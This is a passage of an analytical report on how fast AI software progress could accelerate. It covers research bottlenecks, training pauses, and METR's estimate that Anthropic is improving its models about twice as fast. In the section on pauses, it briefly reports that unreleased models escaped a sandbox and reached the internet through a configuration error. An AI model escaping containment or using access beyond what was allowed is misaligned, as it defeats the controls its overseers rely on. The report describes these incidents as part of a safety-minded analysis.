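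The limit, which the critic attacked, matters least for a hundredfold gain. When Davidson raised its upper end by six orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, but the chance of three years' progress hardly changed. The speed-up and r matter much more, and they are also partly guesses. Reasonable values for them give times from three weeks to nine years. The 40% mainly reflects how much weight Davidson and Houlden gave to each part of that range.

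METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) similarly criticises the AI Futures Project's earlier model for depending too heavily on whether growth in the time horizon speeds up by itself. Changing that one assumption could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The August 2026 version gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers and also uses company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, though the forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

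An error in a model's structure can matter more than an uncertain input, and drawing the inputs at random doesn't reveal such an error. The AI Futures Project's previous model, which supported its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, contained a bug and did not properly account for ideas becoming harder to find. Correcting and improving the model made the forecast date for full coding automation three to five years later, a larger change than any new evidence had caused. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecasters also say that until recently they had left out the time needed to retrain models, and that they may have missed similar delays. A reader of the update noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were not getting closer together, and one of the forecasters agreed that this was a growing worry.

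The AI Futures Project argues that modelling is better than weighing the same considerations by intuition without showing how. Its forecasters don't follow their own results mechanically, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of automation. In December 2025 he expected little new evidence about takeoff speed over the following year, and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more than better measurements of the inputs.

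## What could keep the gain from arriving in months

Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. At that pace, a hundredfold gain would take 40 months. Without help from new chips, research would have to go about 3.3 times as fast to deliver the gain in a year and 6.6 times as fast to deliver it in six months. In the takeoff models, research reaches such speeds because AI companies have an enormous supply of research labour. But AI research also needs chips, time and data, and a shortage of any of them could limit its speed.

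### Compute for experiments

Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the supply of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute for experiments. How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above one, they are substitutes, and enough careful thought can make up for a lack of experiments. If σ is below one, they are complements, and a fixed supply of compute limits research output however much labour a company adds.

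Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula for research effort F:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose research compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weight. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is below one, and labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, effort can rise to at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 at σ = 0.5 and 16 at σ = 0.8. This ceiling is above 3.3 whenever σ is above about 0.63, so a hundredfold gain within a year is possible even if compute and labour are complements. However, a company would need a great deal of labour to get near the ceiling.

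Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below one, progress can become explosive and accelerate endlessly only if proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. In that case a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

To estimate σ, they collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 yearly observations. A company should shift towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

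ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

This gave a σ of 2.58. On that estimate, companies use about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute, so compute and labor look like strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version that counts experiments instead of raw compute. As leading models grow, experiments may have to grow too to reveal anything about them, so they divided research compute by training compute to get the number of experiments a company could run near the frontier. They then estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour can't replace experiments at all.

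The two versions have opposite results because one uses the price of a single operation and the other uses the price of a frontier-scale experiment. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of them per employee, as they would if compute could replace labour. But training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so frontier-scale experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without such experiments.

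Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments is constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards. It falls to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, which would make compute and labour weak complements.

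People who expect a fast takeoff reply that small experiments can substitute for large ones. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A company that has as much compute for research as for training could run one experiment at full scale or a thousand at a thousandth of that scale. Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve, so the same chips can run more of them.

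That last point holds for experiments on models of a fixed ability. If the company also uses better algorithms to train stronger models, the frontier advances as fast as the algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given experiment. Whitfill and Wu note that the number of frontier-scale experiments then stays the same. For the number of useful experiments to grow, AI researchers would have to get better at extrapolating from small experiments, for example by learning at a ten-thousandth of full scale what human researchers learn at a thousandth.

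OpenAI also made its prediction about a method it already knew how to scale up. Small models are a poorer guide to how well new methods will work at large scale, and Josephson found that the most valuable past methods helped little or not at all at small scale. By testing a few small sizes, researchers can detect an advantage that grows smoothly with compute, but they will probably drop a method that makes small models worse.

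DeepSeek-V3 is evidence for both sides. Its developer had limited access to the best chips, and the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. So a company short of compute can find very good methods. But according to Josephson, DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a large run. His study also left out post-training, where developers often run many experiments on smaller models, so a fixed supply of chips may limit that work less.

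More careful thought can replace some experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how much compute an AI researcher's discoveries saved, and found that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 achieved larger savings when it spent more tokens on reasoning. In one set-up, the model had to keep working during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often predicted numerical results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. This supports the view that better judgement gets more out of limited compute, though the extra reasoning also uses compute.

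### The time a training run takes

Ord's point about generation time applies to training runs. In six months, a company can complete two three-month runs but only one four-month run. Researchers have to wait until the next run to use most of the improvements they discover during the current one.

At the sixfold yearly rate estimated for frontier models, efficiency improves about 1.8-fold in four months. If each generation brought that gain, a hundredfold gain would take eight generations, which would fit into six months only if each lasted no more than 23 days. The table shows the same calculation for larger gains, assuming that runs previously took four months, the number of chips stays fixed and each run starts as soon as the last one ends.

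| Efficiency gain per generation | Generations needed for 100× | Longest run that fits into six months | Compute per run, compared with a four-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 8 | 23 days | 19% |
| 3× | 5 | 37 days | 30% |
| 5× | 3 | 61 days | 50% |
| 10× | 2 | 91 days | 75% |

Shorter training runs offset part of the efficiency gain because they use less compute. In the top row, the first 23-day run would have 1.8 times the efficiency of the last four-month run but only 19% of its compute. Its effective compute would be about a third as large, so the new model would be worse than the old one. The third generation would be the first to improve on the old model, and only slightly. After eight generations, efficiency would have risen more than a hundredfold, but the latest run would have only about 22 times the effective compute of the last four-month run.

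A company could avoid this setback by shortening its runs gradually. In Forethought's example, training takes two months and efficiency then improves 30-fold. The company uses a threefold gain to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to train a stronger model. If it keeps doing this, training time delays the acceleration but does not stop it. Companies would have good reason to shorten their runs, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was ready.

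But the company has to find that 30-fold gain while its runs are still long, so most of the delay would come at the beginning. This is a serious problem for a gain that is supposed to take months. Some improvements don't need a long run, such as better fine-tuning, prompts and software tools around the model. These could provide gains for a while, though Ord expects them to run out.

### Work that stays at human speed

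Even if AI systems do most research tasks almost instantly, the remaining tasks can set the pace. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the same problem in computing, where speeding up one part of a program leaves the other parts as slow as before. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as it used to, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

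If AI does nine-tenths of the work a hundred times as fast, the total speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. With infinitely fast AI it would be ten, because the other tenth of the work would still take a tenth of the original time.

A hundredfold gain in six months requires research to go 6.6 times as fast, so a tenfold limit on the speed-up would still allow it. If AI did its part instantly, up to 15% of the work could stay at human speed, or up to 30% if the gain took a year. If AI did nine-tenths of the work only ten times as fast, the total speed-up would be about 5.3, enough for a hundredfold gain in a year but not in six months.

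In Amdahl's law, time spent waiting for a computer counts as much as time spent waiting for a person. If human decisions take up 5% of research time and experiments that nobody can shorten take up another 15%, research can go at most five times as fast. Two obstacles that each look small can therefore combine to rule out the fastest timetables.

Forethought replies that human researchers would have more time for the tasks that AI can't do. That's a good point, but the tenfold limit already allows for it. A team that used to spend a tenth of its time on these tasks could now spend all its time on them and finish ten times as many. Sharing out the work also helps only if people can do it in parallel, and ten managers can't approve a single decision in a tenth of the time.

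A better reply is that companies would change their research to depend less on the slow tasks. Amdahl's law assumes that doing more of one task can never make up for doing less of another. When GovAI's model allows some substitution, the maximum speedup with nine-tenths of tasks automated rises from tenfold to about 370-fold. The share of tasks left to people would also shrink as AI improved.

For now, the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up seems large. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Under Amdahl's law, if half of the work stayed at its old speed, AI could at most double the overall speed.

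### Data, feedback and testing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats data as a possible bottleneck alongside labour and compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, training with a hundred times the compute requires about ten times as much data, so the successor to a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 100 trillion. Collecting that much good new text within months would be very hard.

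Developers can have existing models write some of the training data, but this takes compute. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token, while training a model of the same size on that token takes about 6N. If developers keep everything the model writes, generation adds a third to the compute needed for training. If they keep only one token in ten, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training. Machine-written data is most useful in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check it. However, a new algorithm that learned more from each token might not need any extra data, so a data shortage would block only some routes to a hundredfold gain.

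Training on long tasks adds a further delay, because the result of each attempt isn't known until the end. A project that takes a person a month, or about 170 working hours, would take an AI system working ten times as fast 17 hours per attempt. A 23-day training run would have time for only about 32 rounds of attempting the project and learning from the result. With more chips, the system could make many attempts at once and learn more from each round, but the number of rounds would stay the same. If the project included a laboratory test or another training run, even working ten times as fast would save little time.

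In AI research, a model can quickly learn to fix bugs because it can rerun the program at once. It takes much longer to learn which research directions are worth pursuing, since the answer may come only after weeks of experiments.

Researchers also have to show that a new model is better than the old one. Suppose two models each answer about half of 1,000 questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could easily hide a real improvement of two points or create a false one. Most discoveries bring small gains. On the ability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, a 1.2-fold improvement in efficiency equals only about 3% of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Automated researchers that accepted too many false improvements would waste later experiments building on them.

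Error in predicting text is easier to measure precisely, because researchers can average it over millions of tokens. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity, a measure of this error, its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity could greatly speed up research on pre-training, but it is less useful for judging whether a model can finish a month-long project or will stay within its instructions. Developers would therefore still need slower tests for the abilities that matter most in automated research.

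### Pauses and speed limits

The takeoff models mostly assume that companies go as fast as they can. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately slowed down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

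In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Halting a rollout doesn't by itself prevent the company from using the model for research. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

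OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, which was too short to change the long-run pace much. Even if all progress had stopped during them, they would have added less than a month to the 40 months that a hundredfold gain would take from software alone at today's pace.

Anthropic went further in November, postponing pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). The Straits Times reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, and that it has paused the general release of new frontier models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a long time when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

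A six-week delay would take up a quarter of a six-month timetable, so it could matter much more during a very fast takeoff than it does now. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the delay. But Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, which could slow research for longer than the pause lasts.

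To slow the feedback loop, Anthropic also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. If it took six more generations to reach dangerous levels of ability, he argues, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days.

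A fixed waiting period slows development more when generations are short. On the schedule of eight 23-day generations, waiting 14 days after each one would add 112 days, so the hundredfold gain would take almost ten months instead of six. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait would stretch the same schedule to about 22 months. Both totals are upper limits, since people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

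Forethought suggests that companies commit not to let software progress exceed, for example, five times its recent speed without specific precautions. That limit would prevent the most extreme scenarios but not a hundredfold gain within months. At five times the recent speed, software efficiency would double about every 36 days and increase a hundredfold in eight months. Preventing a hundredfold gain from software alone within a year would require a limit of about 3.3 times the recent speed.

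In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants legislation to include speed limits, since voluntary ones bind only the companies that adopt them. OpenAI, which faces the same difficulty, says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit.

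Public reactions could also keep the pace of AI progress between extremes. Forethought compares this with the COVID pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as infections rose and lifted them as infections fell. People might likewise put up barriers when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow. This would work only if they noticed the acceleration in time and could act within weeks.

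On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Such a limit would restrict frontier progress but not necessarily efficiency, because a company at the permitted level of ability could still make its models a hundred times cheaper to run.

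## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The takeoff models start from AI systems that can do all AI research, which nobody has built yet. But AI companies already use AI for much of their research, so any change in their pace is early evidence about the feedback loop. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

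### What METR saw

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, internal surveys and how much code teams wrote. They also saw how the efficiency of Anthropic's pre-training and reinforcement learning had changed over time. Outside researchers have had to estimate such figures from public models, which is one reason their results differ widely.

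The public still can't see those records. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

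Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

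METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic had reason to want a high estimate because it was about to sell shares to the public, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and fast progress might appeal to investors. It also had reason to want a low estimate, since it treats a doubling of its pace due to AI as a warning threshold.

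### The change in the trend

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two.

METR is less certain overall than that interval suggests. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment think Anthropic is improving its models around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

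The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

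Much of the recent evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card (the technical description published with a new model) for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. People who follow only public releases would therefore notice an acceleration late.

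Part of the change may be a single jump. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, which is about five months of progress at the old pace. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the same line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data well. A jump alone cannot explain the change, because the newest models' scores kept rising faster than the old pace after it. But a forecast should not assume a similar jump every year.

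The benchmarks could also exaggerate the change. They mostly contain well-specified tasks that a computer or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to messier work. But METR also found that growth in the index had sometimes understated the growth in a model's real-world effects.

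### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is surprising, because doubling the pace without faster compute growth should take a very large increase in some other input.

METR guesses that AI labour accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the guess is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, out of a total rise to 1.9 times.

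For now, AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. METR found that AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by themselves, but researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this might change soon.

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than the benchmark scores suggest. In informal polls in October, those with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees.

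In March, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for this to be true, Anthropic's AI systems would have to be as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings as well as in programming. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

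When asked how much more they achieve with AI, people may also report how much faster they work instead. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers at various organisations. Their median answer was that AI tools made them three times as fast, but they thought AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question.

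### Eight times the code

Anthropic also publishes a more objective measure in *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In a note of July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times the code would mean for research as a whole. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them. His simplest model is

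Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Y is a researcher's total output, q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of all other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. Kwa sets β at one half. If AI helps only with coding and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times the code raises total output by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

That model assumes researchers keep spending half their time on coding. They might instead spend less, because they can produce the code they need quickly, or more, because coding has become so productive. Kwa represents this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other research work.

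| Elasticity σ | Code produced per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Total output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

Researchers produce eight times as much code in both rows. In the top row, AI makes coding 23 times as fast, but they spend only about a third as much time on it as before. In the bottom row, AI makes coding only 4.2 times as fast, but they spend almost all their time on it. Total output is nearly the same in both cases, partly by coincidence, because the effect of σ almost disappears when code output grows by a factor of about 7.4.

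Kwa then allows for AI speeding up important code less than routine code, which lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. A more serious problem is that AI may need more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 randomised trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the middle of that range, useful code has grown only about 4.4-fold and total output per researcher has roughly doubled.

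Longer code probably doesn't explain most of the growth. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. But some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have programmed by hand, such as a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is that AI coding tools make a researcher at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive.

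That still doesn't make the company's research 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55 and with compute to the power of 0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up research by a factor of

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

Under this formula, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research. The 12-fold gain in the October polls would make research almost four times as fast, well above METR's upper figure of 3 for overall progress. Either the polls exaggerate the gain, or factors other than labour limit Anthropic's research more than Greenblatt's formula implies.

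### Anthropic's own estimates

In April 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up as "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. In a public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

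In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, objecting in a May review that Anthropic had relied on a small, badly framed staff survey and overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

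In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these estimates.

Work led by Claude can't explain a doubling of research speed, even if the 26% figure is taken at face value. If Claude did 26% of the research instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Most of the speed-up would have to come from AI helping with work that people lead, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR.

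### From twice the pace to a hundredfold gain

METR does not estimate how quickly Anthropic's effective compute is growing, but its figure allows a rough calculation. Earlier trends in hardware and software together suggested growth of 15-fold to 30-fold a year at the frontier. If benchmark scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, scores that rise 1.9 times as fast mean that the logarithm also grows 1.9 times as fast. The yearly growth factors then become

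15^1.9 ≈ 170 and 30^1.9 ≈ 640

At the old rates, a hundredfold gain took a little over 20 or a little over 16 months. Dividing these times by 1.9 gives about 11 and 9 months. The table shows the same arithmetic for METR's other figures.

| Pace compared with the old trend | 100× if the old growth was 15-fold a year | 100× if it was 30-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 20 months | 16 months |
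| 1.1× (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 19 months | 15 months |
| 1.4× (all developers included) | 15 months | 12 months |
| 1.9× (METR's main estimate) | 11 months | 9 months |
| 2.8× (top of the 95% interval) | 7 months | 6 months |

On the main estimate, Anthropic would already have made the hundredfold gain, between October 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. By the earlier conversion, that gain is worth about 20 to 25 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is a large improvement but far from an intelligence explosion. The gain is in the ability of the best models, and does not mean that any model became a hundred times cheaper to run.

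The calculation assumes that Anthropic's effective compute used to grow at the same rate as the industry's. The public can't check this because Anthropic has redacted its training compute figures. Its models gained about 14 points a year before Mythos, close to the roughly 15 that Epoch AI found for the best models overall. But two companies can make the same progress with different combinations of chips and algorithms.

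The assumption about logarithms is more doubtful. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as in the earlier calculation, all of the acceleration would have to come from better software. Dividing the new yearly factors by five gives software growth of about 34-fold to 128-fold a year, compared with the old rates of threefold and sixfold. Software research would therefore have to be going roughly three times as fast as before, rather than twice.

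Software growth that fast is hard to believe. Even the lower figure is far above any well-supported estimate for the frontier, and the upper one is twice the highest average Scher found for catch-up. Some of the rise in scores probably came from training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks, which doesn't make training more efficient in general.

Kwa's estimate implies a slower timetable. If AI makes software research 1.77 times as fast but doesn't affect the growth of training compute, total progress is only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as before, and a hundredfold gain takes 12 to 16 months. But his estimate is for the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic has trained more capable models since then. The 9 to 11 months therefore look like the optimistic end of a range that runs to about 16 months.

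### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Progress that is twice as fast is not necessarily self-sustaining. Self-sustaining progress would require returns to research, r, above one without extra chips or people, and AI companies have been adding both. Naam thinks the loop is still five to ten times too weak. METR's assessment shows that the loop has a measurable effect, but not how strong it would be if the chip supply stopped growing.

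Growth in compute still accounts for a large part of the increase in research effort. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises total research effort about 1.6-fold a year even if AI doesn't make anyone more productive. Researchers need some of that increase only to maintain the same pace of progress as ideas get harder to find. If spending on chips slowed, AI labour would have to make up the difference before it could speed up progress.

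METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which makes this the hardest part of the assessment for outsiders to judge.

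Others have drawn much stronger conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on thezvi, that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on research automation and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Such an extrapolation assumes the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. But researchers tend to hand over the easiest work first, so the last tasks could take much longer than the trend suggests.

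Forecasts have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their surprise is a reason to take a further speed-up seriously. If the pace doubled smoothly over the next year from METR's main estimate, the next hundredfold gain would take 7 or 8 months instead of 9 to 11.

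Researchers may have trouble detecting such a change, because Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the company's benchmarks. Public models present the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from later in November, describes the abilities most relevant to AI research as improving quickly and getting harder to measure.
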